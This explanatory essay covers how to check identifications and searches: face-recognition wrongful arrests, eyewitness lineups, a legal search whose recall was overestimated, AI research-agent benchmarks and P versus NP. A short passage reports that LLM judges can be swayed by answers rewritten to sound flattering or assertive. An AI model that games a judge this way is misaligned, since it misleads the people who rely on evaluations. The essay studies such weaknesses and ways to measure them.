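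In the Detroit case, police held Porcha Woodruff for ten hours when she was eight months pregnant. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit, and according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*, the judge found that the arresting officer had not known about the flawed face recognition. A match can pass from one officer to another without any account of its reliability, and it may look like an established fact by the time it leads to an arrest.

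CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count includes only the cases that came to light, and without the total number of searches, it gives little indication of how often searches go wrong. The harm can last well beyond the arrest. In a second Jacksonville case, which Payne (2026) investigated in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, a court order separated an innocent man from his daughter, and a police report still existed even though a judge had ordered the authorities to expunge the case.

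### Evidence the search did not use

The million-record face search in the previous section produced 475 right hits and about 1,000 wrong ones per 1,000 searches. Suppose the police show every hit to an eyewitness, who confirms 95% of the right ones but also 80% of the wrong ones, because they look like the culprit. Suppose instead that the police check whether each person's car was near the crime that day, and that this is true of 95% of the culprits but only 1% of the people the search picked wrongly.

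| Evidence added to the face match | Right hits that remain | Wrong hits that remain | Share of remaining hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 1,000 | 32% |
| An eyewitness who recognises the face | 451 | 800 | 36% |
| The car's location | 451 | 10 | 98% |

The eyewitness and the car records confirm the same share of culprits, but they differ in how often they confirm an innocent lookalike. The eyewitness might reject 99% of strangers chosen at random, so in a test that used such strangers, she would seem as useful as the car records.

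In Dillon's case, the police had evidence of this better kind and, he alleges, left it out of the warrant application. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a search of licence plate records indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county on the days around the incident, and he lived too far from the restaurant to plausibly be a "regular" there. If these allegations are right, the detective needed only to give proper weight to records he already had, not to find a better face recognition program or a second eyewitness.

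Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, used face recognition to identify him as a check fraud suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that federal judge S. Chad Meredith ruled on November 6, 2026, that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He allowed Osorio's lawsuit to continue and, at this stage, refused the detective qualified immunity, a defence that often protects officials from such claims. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

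The detective reportedly had reason to doubt the software's match. According to Uniting Now's newsletter article *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (2026), the software matched the suspect both to an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to another man's Facebook profile. At most one of them could have been the suspect at the bank, so at least one match was false.

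The ruling's reported wording leaves unclear what counts as corroboration. The police who arrested Dillon could say they had some, because an eyewitness had picked him out. A rule that accepts any second opinion would still allow such arrests. Preventing them would require a rule that demands evidence that doesn't depend on how the suspect looks, such as travel records, a phone's location or stolen goods in his possession.

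In the Madrid case, a second fingerprint could have served this purpose. The Spanish police matched Daoud to two prints on the bag, but the FBI had determined in March that one of them was not Mayfield's. This did not clear Mayfield, since different people could have touched the bag. But if an innocent man's print resembles the culprit's on one finger, there is no particular reason to expect a resemblance on another, so a second matching print is much better evidence than a second opinion on the first.

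New information is not always useful evidence, even if the search didn't use it. After the match, FBI agents learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and a lawyer who had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that the Laboratory might have caught its mistake if it had matched the print to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. Yet many innocent people share Mayfield's religion, and lawyers routinely represent criminals. The agents were also investigating him because of the fingerprint, and an investigation of almost anyone will turn up something that seems to fit.

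## Is one candidate easier to judge than several?

Police can ask an eyewitness about a suspect in two ways. In a showup, they present him alone and ask whether he is the culprit. In a lineup, they present him among fillers, people they know to be innocent, and ask whether the culprit is there. The showup is the purer check, since the witness judges one claim about one candidate. A lineup is a small search, because the witness doesn't know which person the police suspect and may choose anyone or no one.

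Most experiments have found that witnesses are worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones in showups than in lineups, even though a showup looks easier because the witness has only one face to judge. Showups remain common because the police can hold one within minutes of a crime and need no fillers. Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* that more than 60% of US police agencies use them.

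### Which mistakes the police can catch

When an eyewitness wrongly says yes at a showup, the police can't tell from the answer that it is wrong, and they now have more evidence against a man they already suspected. A lineup exposes some mistakes, because a witness who picks a filler must be wrong. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues call this error relatively harmless in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (2026), since the filler is in no danger of arrest. The police also learn that this witness has a poor memory of the culprit or is willing to guess.

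A witness can still pick an innocent suspect from a lineup, and that mistake is as hard to notice as in a showup, where she sees only the suspect. But if all six people in a lineup fit her memory equally well and she picks one, it will be the suspect only one time in six.

Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, give these results from an earlier experiment, which included both fair lineups and some in which the suspect stood out:

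| Witness's answer | Showup, guilty suspect | Showup, innocent suspect | Lineup, guilty suspect | Lineup, innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | 59% | 41% | 73% | 20% |
| Picks a filler | – | – | 9% | 42% |
| Picks nobody | 41% | 59% | 18% | 38% |

When the suspect was innocent, 62% of lineup witnesses picked somebody, compared with 41% of showup witnesses. Lineup witnesses therefore made more mistakes, but about two thirds of those who made a mistake picked a filler, so the innocent suspect was half as likely to be picked in a lineup as in a showup.

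### Better judgement or more caution?

Fillers draw choices away from guilty suspects as well as innocent ones, so the drop from 41% to 20% does not by itself show that lineups improve a witness's judgement. A stricter threshold has a similar effect on a matching system, which then accepts fewer matches, both correct and incorrect. Researchers therefore ask witnesses how confident they are and draw an ROC curve, treating each level of confidence as a threshold. A procedure discriminates better if witnesses identify more guilty suspects at the same rate of false identifications.

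In one large experiment, researchers randomly assigned 10,433 participants to a showup, which presents only one person, or to a lineup of 3, 6, 9 or 12 people, with or without the culprit. Participants were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones with lineups than with showups, but a lineup of 12 was no better than a lineup of 3. Adding more people to the lineup only made participants less likely to choose the suspect, whether he was guilty or innocent.

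*A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification* (2021), which combined 14 experiments with 17,088 participants, found the same trade-off. Larger lineups protect innocent suspects better but make guilty ones harder to identify. The best size therefore depends on how often suspects are guilty and how much worse it is to accuse an innocent person than to miss a culprit.

Suppose that witnesses identify 60% of guilty suspects and 12% of innocent ones from a small lineup, and 50% and 6% from a large one. Suppose also that a missed culprit counts as 1 unit of harm and a false identification as 10, a ratio that goes back to the jurist William Blackstone. If 50 of 100 suspects are guilty, the small lineup produces 20 misses and 6 false identifications, for a total harm of 80, and the large one produces a total of 55. If 90 are guilty, the totals are 48 for the small lineup and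 51 for the large one. The meta-analysis found that at Blackstone's ratio, larger lineups do less harm for most proportions of guilty suspects.

Unlike some other studies, *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* found no advantage for fair lineups over showups. However, it tested people on repeated blocks of faces, which differs from witnessing a single crime.

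### Why would more faces help?

The psychologist Gary Wells and his colleagues attribute the advantage to filler siphoning, in which fillers draw wrong choices away from an innocent suspect. They draw fewer choices away from a guilty suspect, because he matches the witness's memory better. On this account, the witness is no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed a different explanation, diagnostic feature detection. Suppose the culprit had a shaved head. At a showup, an innocent man with a shaved head may look familiar for that reason alone. If everyone in a lineup has a shaved head, the witness can see that this feature doesn't help tell them apart and rely on others, which improves her judgement.

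Wetmore and colleagues tested siphoning with a computer model of eyewitness memory. The model represents the culprit as 100 random numbers and the witness's memory as an imperfect copy of them. The simulated witness picks the face that best matches the memory, provided the match exceeds a threshold. Across 10,000 simulated witnesses, siphoning gave lineups a small advantage. When the researchers fitted the model to the experiment in the table above, it came close to the lineup results but predicted that witnesses would pick the innocent suspect in only 11% of showups, compared with 41% in the experiment.

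The model fitted much better once the simulated witnesses differed in how good a match they required. This variation made showups worse and left lineups almost unchanged, without making fillers draw away more errors, which suggests a third explanation. A witness who is eager to choose may say yes to almost any lone suspect, but in a lineup she still has to choose the best match of six.

Colloff and Wixted (2019), in *Why are lineups better than showups?*, ran an experiment in which fillers could not siphon mistaken identifications away from the suspect. Over 3,600 students watched videos of staged crimes. Some saw a suspect alone, and others saw him outlined in red beside five similar faces they could not choose. Both groups answered the same yes-or-no question about the suspect. If fillers help only by absorbing errors, these extra faces should make no difference.

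In the last of three experiments, seeing extra faces evidently did help, even though nobody could pick them. The researchers measured the area under the part of the ROC curve that covers yes answers. It was 0.03 with the extra faces, 0.03 for an ordinary lineup and 0.01 for an ordinary showup.

Comparing faces probably helps, but Colloff and Wixted's experiments do not show that it accounts for the whole advantage of lineups. The first found no overall benefit from comparing faces, which they attributed to an innocent suspect who looked too much like one of the culprits. The second replaced that suspect and found a benefit for "yes" answers, but it was no longer statistically significant when they included the "no" answers. In the third, a model fitted to the witnesses' judgements gave nearly equal scores, 1.25 for the ordinary lineup and 1.23 for the showup.

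The 10,433-person experiment does not settle the matter either. Its researchers had predicted from diagnostic feature detection that very few fillers would be enough. But when Wetmore and colleagues simulated fair lineups with siphoning alone, adding people beyond the third also produced no improvement.

Pennekamp and colleagues looked for evidence of feature detection in eye movements. They edited photographs so that everyone in a lineup had the same eyes, nose or mouth, and tracked the gaze of 100 participants. People did not look less at the shared feature, and where they looked did not predict their accuracy. This counts against the idea that witnesses shift their gaze to the more useful features, but it does not rule out Colloff and Wixted's version, in which the comparison is automatic.

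### When nobody is known to be innocent

When police have no suspect, they sometimes take a witness to a place where the culprit might be. In 1981, police walked a girl through a high school after she had been raped and shot, and she identified a student named Randall Ayers, who was wrongly convicted. In a doctoral thesis, *The Field View*, Kavetski (2016) compared this open-ended procedure with lineups and showups.

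Students watched a video of a woman stealing a debit card in a library. After 15 minutes on another task, they saw a filmed walk past six people (the field view), a lineup of six still images from that film, or a short clip of one person. The results for 383 participants were as follows.

| | Field view | Lineup | Showup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: picked her | 64% | 56% | 66% |
| Culprit absent: picked anyone | 36% | 36% | 5% |
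| Culprit absent: false identification of a possible suspect | 36% | 13% | 5% |

When the culprit was absent, witnesses chose somebody equally often in the field view and the lineup. The false identification rates differed because the police know that five people in the lineup are innocent, whereas anyone picked in a field view becomes a suspect. Kavetski recalculated the false identification rate as if the police had suspected one particular person in the field view and known the others to be innocent. When the others resembled the culprit, it fell to 5%.

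The showup's 5% is weak evidence for showups, even though it is the best figure in the table. Only 77 people saw a showup, about half of them with an innocent suspect, so the figure represents about two mistakes. The difference from the lineup was not statistically significant. The showup also included no hint from the police. In another experiment Kavetski describes, showups led to false identifications 19.4% of the time and lineups 7.5%. Telling witnesses that the police believed the evidence pointed to the suspect increased false identifications only in showups.

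The raw rates also measure different risks, because a field view exposes six people to accusation and a showup exposes one. If witnesses accuse someone in 36% of field views, the risk is about 6% for each of the six, which is close to the risk for the one person in a showup. By Daugman's formula, six independent checks with a 5% error rate would produce at least one false accept 26% of the time. Much of the field view's extra danger therefore comes from the number of people the witness looks at. It may be no worse than a showup for any one bystander, but it is far more likely to put some innocent person under suspicion.

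### How much a confident answer is worth

One advantage of a showup over a lineup is that even a "no" refers to a particular person. Colloff and Wixted found that a confident "no" at a showup was good evidence of innocence, while a confident rejection of a lineup was less informative. They suggested that after a witness rejects a lineup, the police could point out the suspect and ask how sure she is that he is not the culprit.

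Mickes and colleagues tested confidence in live showups with 229 visitors to a science festival. Each visitor saw an actor for ten seconds and, about five minutes later, saw either the same actor or a different one. The visitors correctly identified 86% of the "guilty" actors and wrongly identified 6% of the "innocent" ones. All 72 people who said the actor was definitely the same were right, and confident rejections were right 92% of the time.

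The researchers also studied 153 real showups in Denver and Hartford, using former prosecutors' ratings of the evidence as a proxy for guilt. Excluding ambiguous cases, the evidence was strong in 72 of the 79 cases with a "definite" identification, but in only 4 of the 10 where the witness thought the suspect was "possibly" the culprit. This is encouraging, but a confident identification may itself lead the police to look harder for other evidence.

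Neither study compared showups with lineups, and the festival was an easy test. Confidence is a useful guide to accuracy only if the procedure itself hasn't created it. In an earlier experiment that Mickes and colleagues describe, suspects stood beside a police officer as if handcuffed, and witnesses made half of their false identifications with high confidence.

### One answer or two for an AI judge

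An AI judge can score one answer at a time or choose the better of two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which chatbot answer in each pair four open models preferred. They then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges reversed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately.

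This does not make single scores better in general. *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies in which comparing pairs was typically more reliable, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that single scores are easier to manipulate with answers designed to fool the judge.

Comparing candidates seems to draw attention to their differences. In a fair lineup, everyone fits the description of the culprit, so the remaining differences are useful. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added a difference unrelated to quality. A lineup can also reveal a witness's mistake, because some of the people in it are known to be innocent. An ordinary pair of answers lacks this check because neither answer is known to be wrong.

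### Measuring a checker with known errors

Because the police know that fillers are innocent, they can estimate how often witnesses pick innocent suspects, even without knowing which suspects are innocent. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* explains that in a fair lineup, an innocent suspect is as likely to be picked as any filler. With five fillers, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about once for every five times they pick a filler.

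*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) gives the results of 348 lineups held by the Houston police. The last column below divides the filler choices by five to estimate how often witnesses picked an innocent suspect. If the lineups were fair, this is an upper estimate, because some witnesses picked fillers when the culprit was present.

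| Witness's confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Innocent suspects picked, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | about 3 |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | about 7 |
| Low | 15 | 54 | about 11 |

On these figures, at most about 5% of the confident identifications were wrong, while as many as 72% of the hesitant ones may have been. If the police had held 348 showups instead, they could have counted the yes answers but could not have estimated from that count how many were wrong. Using a statistical model of the same data, Wixted and Mickes estimated that 65% of the lineups contained an innocent suspect.

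An overseer can measure how often a human reviewer or an AI judge accepts wrong answers by mixing in answers she knows are wrong, as the Inspector General proposed doing with decoy fingerprints.

However, the known errors must be as tempting as the real ones. The innocent suspect who spoiled Colloff and Wixted's first experiment drew 45% of the choices when other witnesses saw the same six faces as a lineup, compared with 17% expected by chance. Anyone who used the number of filler choices to estimate his risk of being picked would have put it far too low. A suspect found by a face recognition search, like Robert Dillon, poses the same problem. Fillers who merely fit a witness's description would give him little protection, and because they would rarely be chosen, the witness would look more reliable than she is.

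## Why can a searcher not see what the search missed?

A searcher can examine what a search returned but not what it missed, and so can badly overestimate how much it found. In Blair and Maron's (1985) *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, two lawyers who knew their subject well believed they had found more than 75% of the documents relevant to each of their questions. On average, they had found about 20%, and probably less.

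### The lawyers' search

The lawyers had led a company's defence in a lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, later identified it as a $237 million dispute over the building of San Francisco's BART rail system. Their collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. They used STAIRS, an IBM program that finds documents containing particular words or combinations of words.

The lawyers made 51 requests for information. For each one, a paralegal who knew the case wrote the queries and sent the lawyer copies of the documents that looked relevant. The lawyer graded every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as she liked. A request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had chosen that figure as the minimum they needed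 to defend the case.

Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their own methods.

| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 79% | 19.6% | 100% |
| Recall | 20% | 2.8% | 78.7% |

The lawyers had certified that each of the 40 searches found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but only one did. In the search that found the smallest share, every document the lawyer received was relevant.

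### Why the results looked complete

Suppose a search returns 100 documents and the lawyer finds that 79 of them are relevant. If the collection holds 100 relevant documents, recall is 79%. If it holds 395, recall is 20%. The lawyer has the same 100 documents either way, and she can't find out which figure is right by reading them more carefully. She can calculate the search's precision from those documents alone, but recall also depends on the relevant documents the search missed.

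Blair called this illusion the "fallacy of abundance", a term the information scientist Don Swanson used in 1960. In a large collection, almost any sensible query finds something relevant. A scientist commits the fallacy by treating plenty of material on a subject as evidence that little remains hidden.

It is less clear whether the lawyers stopped because the documents they had found looked good. Blair and Maron tested this by looking at the requests where the lawyer had accepted the first batch. Precision in those batches averaged 85%, compared with 79% overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lawyers may simply have assumed that the program worked. IBM claimed that its internal studies had found recall of 80–90%.

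Knowing the case did not stop the lawyers from missing documents either. According to Blair, they and the paralegals had seen every document in the collection, having spent a year choosing them. They also judged relevance very well, and gave almost the same grades when the researchers sent them the same documents again. But to find a document with STAIRS, a searcher has to recall words it contains, which is much harder than recognising the document when she sees it.

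For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with some relevant names. People who might have been to blame had instead written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there.

The searchers could not compensate with broader queries, because a single common word could return more than 10,000 documents. They added words to shorten the list, but each addition also excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron calculated how quickly this reduces recall. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of a given word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. If these chances are independent, a query that requires five such words will find a given relevant document with probability 0.7^10, or less than 3%.

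### Estimating recall

To calculate recall, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed. The simplest method would have been to ask the lawyers to grade a random sample of the documents the search had not returned. But for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the collection were relevant. Blair later put the usual number at 100 to 200 documents, or 0.25–0.5%. The researchers also took a random sample of the whole collection as a control, and it contained no missed relevant documents.

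They therefore looked where missed documents were most likely to be. If a lawyer's query had required the words A, B, C and D, they examined the documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then those with A, B and D but not C, and so on. A four-word query produces 14 such groups, which do not overlap with one another or with the documents the lawyer has already seen. The researchers also added synonyms that the paralegals had not thought of. They drew random samples from the promising groups and sent them to the lawyers, who did not know that the search had missed these documents. They used the share of relevant documents in each sample to estimate the share in the whole group.

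The 20% is an estimate of the maximum possible recall, because the calculation excluded relevant documents outside these groups. Blair and Maron thought they might have found less than half of what the lawyers had missed.

A study of this kind can show that a search failed, but not that it succeeded. If the researchers had found few missed documents, they might have been looking in the wrong places. Blair pointed out that this rewards bad evaluators, since someone who makes little effort to find missed documents will report high recall. The serious effort made in this study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

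### Salton's objections

Gerard Salton, a computer scientist who had helped develop automatic text searching, thought Blair and Maron had drawn the wrong conclusion. They had argued that full-text search works badly in large collections, and that subject terms assigned by human indexers could work better. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) objected that they had not compared the two methods. He also considered 20% recall with about 75% precision typical of working systems, and even rather good.

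His main evidence came from Medlars, a medical search service whose documents had been indexed by hand. Narrow searches by its users had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as the lawyers' searches. Broad searches of its 700,000 documents raised recall to 89% but lowered precision to 20%. Users had to look through 500 to 600 documents, which is a lot of work but less than the thousands Blair and Maron had feared. In a test on 44,000 NASA documents, searching the text of titles and abstracts had 78% recall, compared with 56% for searching terms assigned by indexers.

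Blair conceded in 1996 that he and Maron had not compared full-text search with manual indexing. He also accepted that full-text search had become easier to justify, because most documents now began as computer files and nobody had to type them in. But he argued that recall figures from different studies are hard to compare, since they depend on how thoroughly each evaluator looked for missed documents. He thought conditions in the lawsuit had been unusually good, because the searchers knew the documents and IBM used these searchers to demonstrate STAIRS to customers.

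Salton was right that the study could not show which indexing method was better, but his objections do not explain why the lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents when they had found 20%. If 20% is typical of searches that return mostly relevant documents, many other searchers have probably made the same mistake.

### How many rejected documents must someone read?

A random sample of the documents that a search left behind can limit how much it missed, even if the sample contains nothing relevant. Suppose that a share p of the rejected documents is relevant. The probability that a random sample of n documents contains none of them is

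(1 − p)^n

If 1% of the rejected documents are relevant, a random sample of 299 has less than a 5% chance of containing none of them. A reader who finds nothing relevant in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of the rejected pile is relevant. For a small limit p, the reader needs a sample of roughly 3/p documents, so a limit ten times as strict requires a sample ten times as large.

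The limit is on a share of the pile, and a small share of a large pile can be a great many documents.

| Documents read, none relevant | Largest share that could be relevant | Relevant documents that could remain among 40,000 | Relevant documents that could remain among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | about 400 | 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 40 | 10,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | fewer than 4 | 1,000 |

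Suppose a team has found 1,000 relevant documents in a collection of 10 million. It then reads 2,995 of the rejected documents and finds none that are relevant. Up to 10,000 relevant documents could still be missing, so recall could be as low as 9%. To be 95% confident of having found three quarters of the relevant documents, the team would have to read about 90,000 rejected ones and find none that are relevant.

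The lawyers' collection was much smaller, but its relevant documents were so rare that sampling would still have been laborious. If 150 documents were relevant to a request and the search found 30 of them, the other 120 would remain among nearly 40,000 documents. A random sample of 299 would contain none of the 120 about 41% of the time. To confirm 75% recall, the lawyer would have to show that no more than 10 relevant documents were missing. If 11 were missing, a random sample of 24% of the pile would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them, so she would have to read some 9,600 documents without finding any relevant ones.

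It takes much less reading to discover that a search has failed than to confirm that it was complete. If 120 relevant documents remain in the pile, someone reading it in random order would find the first after about 330 documents on average. That one document proves that the search was incomplete. Reading hundreds of documents without finding a relevant one proves very little, and so does an audit that finds no misbehaviour by an AI system.

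These calculations assume that the reader recognises a relevant document when she sees one. The lawyers were very good at this, but a reader who overlooks half the relevant documents in her sample would need to read twice as many documents for the same assurance.

### When to stop

Most searchers do not read thousands of rejected documents before they stop. According to Blair, they more commonly stop because they have enough for their purpose or because they give up. Having enough is a sensible reason to stop if a searcher needs only a few good examples, but a poor one if she needs nearly everything, because she then has to know how much there is.

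A searcher might also stop when further queries return nothing new. Blair and Maron's search for documents about "trap correction", a technical matter in the lawsuit, shows how this can go wrong. They found that some documents called it the "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". Its inventor had called it the "Roman circle method", and people in the city where it was tested called it the "air truck". Each new name led to relevant documents that searches for the earlier names had missed.

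If the researchers had kept trying variations on "trap correction", they would soon have stopped finding new results and might have concluded that they had everything, even though they would have exhausted only one name. They stopped after more than 40 hours of searching because they had run out of time, and they saw no reason to think they had found every name.

### AI research agents

AI research agents search the web in many steps and report what they find. Unlike the lawyers, they do not have to guess exact words, because modern search engines also find related wording, but they still have to decide when a list is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 900 questions that tests how well they do this. To answer one question, an agent must list every country that had between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles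 immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

Gupta and colleagues describe knowing when to stop as perhaps the most critical skill the benchmark tests. An agent has to distinguish not having found something yet from having good reason to think it doesn't exist. Some agents stopped too soon, while others padded their lists with doubtful items.

An AI judge compares the agent's list with a reference list. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The researchers also counted how many lists were exactly right. These were the results for the two best systems in January 2026:

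| | Gemini Deep Research Agent | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right list | 66% | 65% |
| Every right item, plus wrong ones | 10% | 8% |
| Some right items, but not all | 14% | 13% |
| No right items | 10% | 14% |
| F1 | 82 | 79 |

Scores have risen since then. Anthropic's Claude models reached about 94%, according to the newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by thezvi, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* lists an F1 of 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. But a high F1 does not mean that most lists are complete. An agent that always found nine of the ten right items and no wrong ones would also have an F1 of about 95, without ever producing a complete list.

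OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* gives results from a stricter test, in which an answer counts only if it contains every expected item and nothing else. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many AI models, ran the test with several models and search engines. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best result, with complete answers to 77% of the questions when it had up to 25 turns to search. With the same search engine, it answered 58% completely with five turns and 35% with one. The agents could read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages, so an agent with better tools would probably do better.

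Stopping too soon explains many incomplete lists, but an agent can also overlook a whole part of the question. In one of OpenRouter's examples, an agent had to find the universities that appeared near the top of three different rankings. It correctly named Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. A reader who checked the two names would have found no mistake, but the record of the agent's searches shows no separate search for one of the three rankings. The agent did report only 55% confidence in its answer.

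### Building a search whose completeness can be checked

A benchmark that tests whether lists are complete needs a complete list to compare them with, and the people who compile that list may miss something too. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions with fixed answers, often from a named source, and having three reviewers research each question independently. When a question refers to a single table of countries, a reviewer can go through every row, so the only thing to search for is the table.

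*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that no one can produce a reliable reference list for more open-ended questions. Its example is a question about whether a virtual singer called KAF had ever hosted a radio show, and which of her shows had the most episodes. One person found no shows, another found a short series, and a more systematic search later found several longer ones. If the reference list is incomplete, an agent will lose marks for correct answers that the list is missing.

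Their benchmark, VERITAS, doesn't need a complete list because it asks for one hidden item. It hides the item with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. Anyone can compute the hash of a song title instantly, but they can't practically work backwards from the hash to the title. VERITAS might give an agent the hash of one song by a particular artist and ask which song it is. The agent can't find the answer by searching for the artist's style or the year of release, so it has to collect the titles and hash them one by one until one matches.

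If the agent examines T of the N candidates, it has a T/N chance of finding a single hidden item. If there are k hidden items, its chance of finding them all is about (T/N)^k. An agent that examines half the candidates will find a single hidden item half the time, but if there are four, it will find them all only about 6% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models on three levels of difficulty, giving each model four attempts at every task. A medium task combines seven searches. A hard task requires the agent to look up a detail about each candidate, such as the identifier of a change to a program's code. The hardest tasks combine seven searches of that kind. The table gives the share of tasks that the two best models solved at least once.

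| | Medium | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 36.7% | 6.7% |

None of the other seven models solved more than 18% of the tasks at any level. GPT-5 opened an average of 102 web pages per attempt on medium tasks but only 28 on the hardest ones, even though there was more to search. This suggests that it often stopped searching early. Newer models would probably score higher, as they do on DeepSearchQA.

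An agent can answer correctly in VERITAS without examining every candidate. If there is one hidden item, an agent that goes through the candidates in random order will find it about halfway through on average. The benchmark's makers must also have known about the hidden item, so the test cannot measure whether agents would find items so obscure that the makers missed them. Success over many tasks is still good evidence of wide coverage, because an agent that regularly skipped half the candidates would fail about half the time.

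VERITAS is less useful for testing whether an agent knows when to stop. The matching hash proves that the agent has found the right item, and anyone can check it without repeating the search. An agent without a match knows to keep searching, because the task guarantees that one exists. If a user instead asks the agent for every clinical trial of a vaccine, nothing about the last trial it finds will show whether there is another.

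## When is checking an answer easier than finding one?

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates this with a housing puzzle. A university has 100 dormitory places for 400 applicants, and the Dean has supplied a list of pairs of incompatible students. The organiser must choose 100 students without including any pair on the list.

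If a coworker proposes a selection of 100 students from the 400, a computer can check it almost instantly by looking for each of its 4,950 pairs on the Dean's list of incompatible pairs. Finding a valid selection from scratch seems far harder. There are about 10^96 possible selections, more than the number of atoms in the known universe, so no computer could ever try them all. A cleverer method might exist, but nobody has found one that is quick for every list.

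"Quick" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists call polynomial time. With 800 applicants and 200 places, a selection contains 19,900 pairs, about four times as many as before, while the number of possible selections rises from about 10^96 to about 10^194.

The coworker's selection is a witness, because the organiser can check it without repeating his search. She doesn't need to know how he found it, or even to trust him.

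### What one example can prove

Suppose the coworker says instead that no acceptable selection exists. He may have tried a million selections and found an incompatible pair in every one, but almost all of the 10^96 remain untested. Logicians call "there is an x such that…" an existential claim, and one example proves it. "There is no x such that…" is a universal claim because it applies to every x, and failed examples prove it only if they cover all the possibilities.

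Claims about software divide in the same way. If a tester says "this input crashes the program", anyone can check by running the program on that input. "No input crashes the program" is much harder to confirm. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. A reviewer who reports that a program has no bugs is making a universal claim of this kind, and so is the lawyer who says that no important documents are missing.

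Some universal claims have a short witness. The coworker might notice that the 400 students fall into 99 groups, and that within each group every pair is on the Dean's list. No selection can include two students from the same group, so none can have more than 99 students. The organiser can check the groups quickly and be certain that the puzzle has no solution. A proof that a program never crashes would also be a witness of this kind. But in many unsolvable puzzles, the students can't be divided this way. If every unsolvable puzzle of this kind had a short proof of unsolvability, NP would equal another class called co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

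### P versus NP and the 2026 refutation

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and the P versus NP question is whether P contains everything in NP. If it does, there is a quick method that either solves the dormitory puzzle or shows that it has no solution. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard this conjecture as the most fundamental in their field, but nobody has proved it.

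In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must find values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy every condition on a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Anyone can check proposed values by going through the list once. Under the hypothesis, finding values that work takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the time by a fixed factor.

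The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal model found the core algorithm without human input.

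The refutation changes how large the gap between finding and checking must be but does not close it, because the new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. Fortnow adds that the algorithm offers nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

The algorithm will not help anyone with a real puzzle either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The main effect is on theory. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard, including a form of the dormitory puzzle, and those arguments no longer work.

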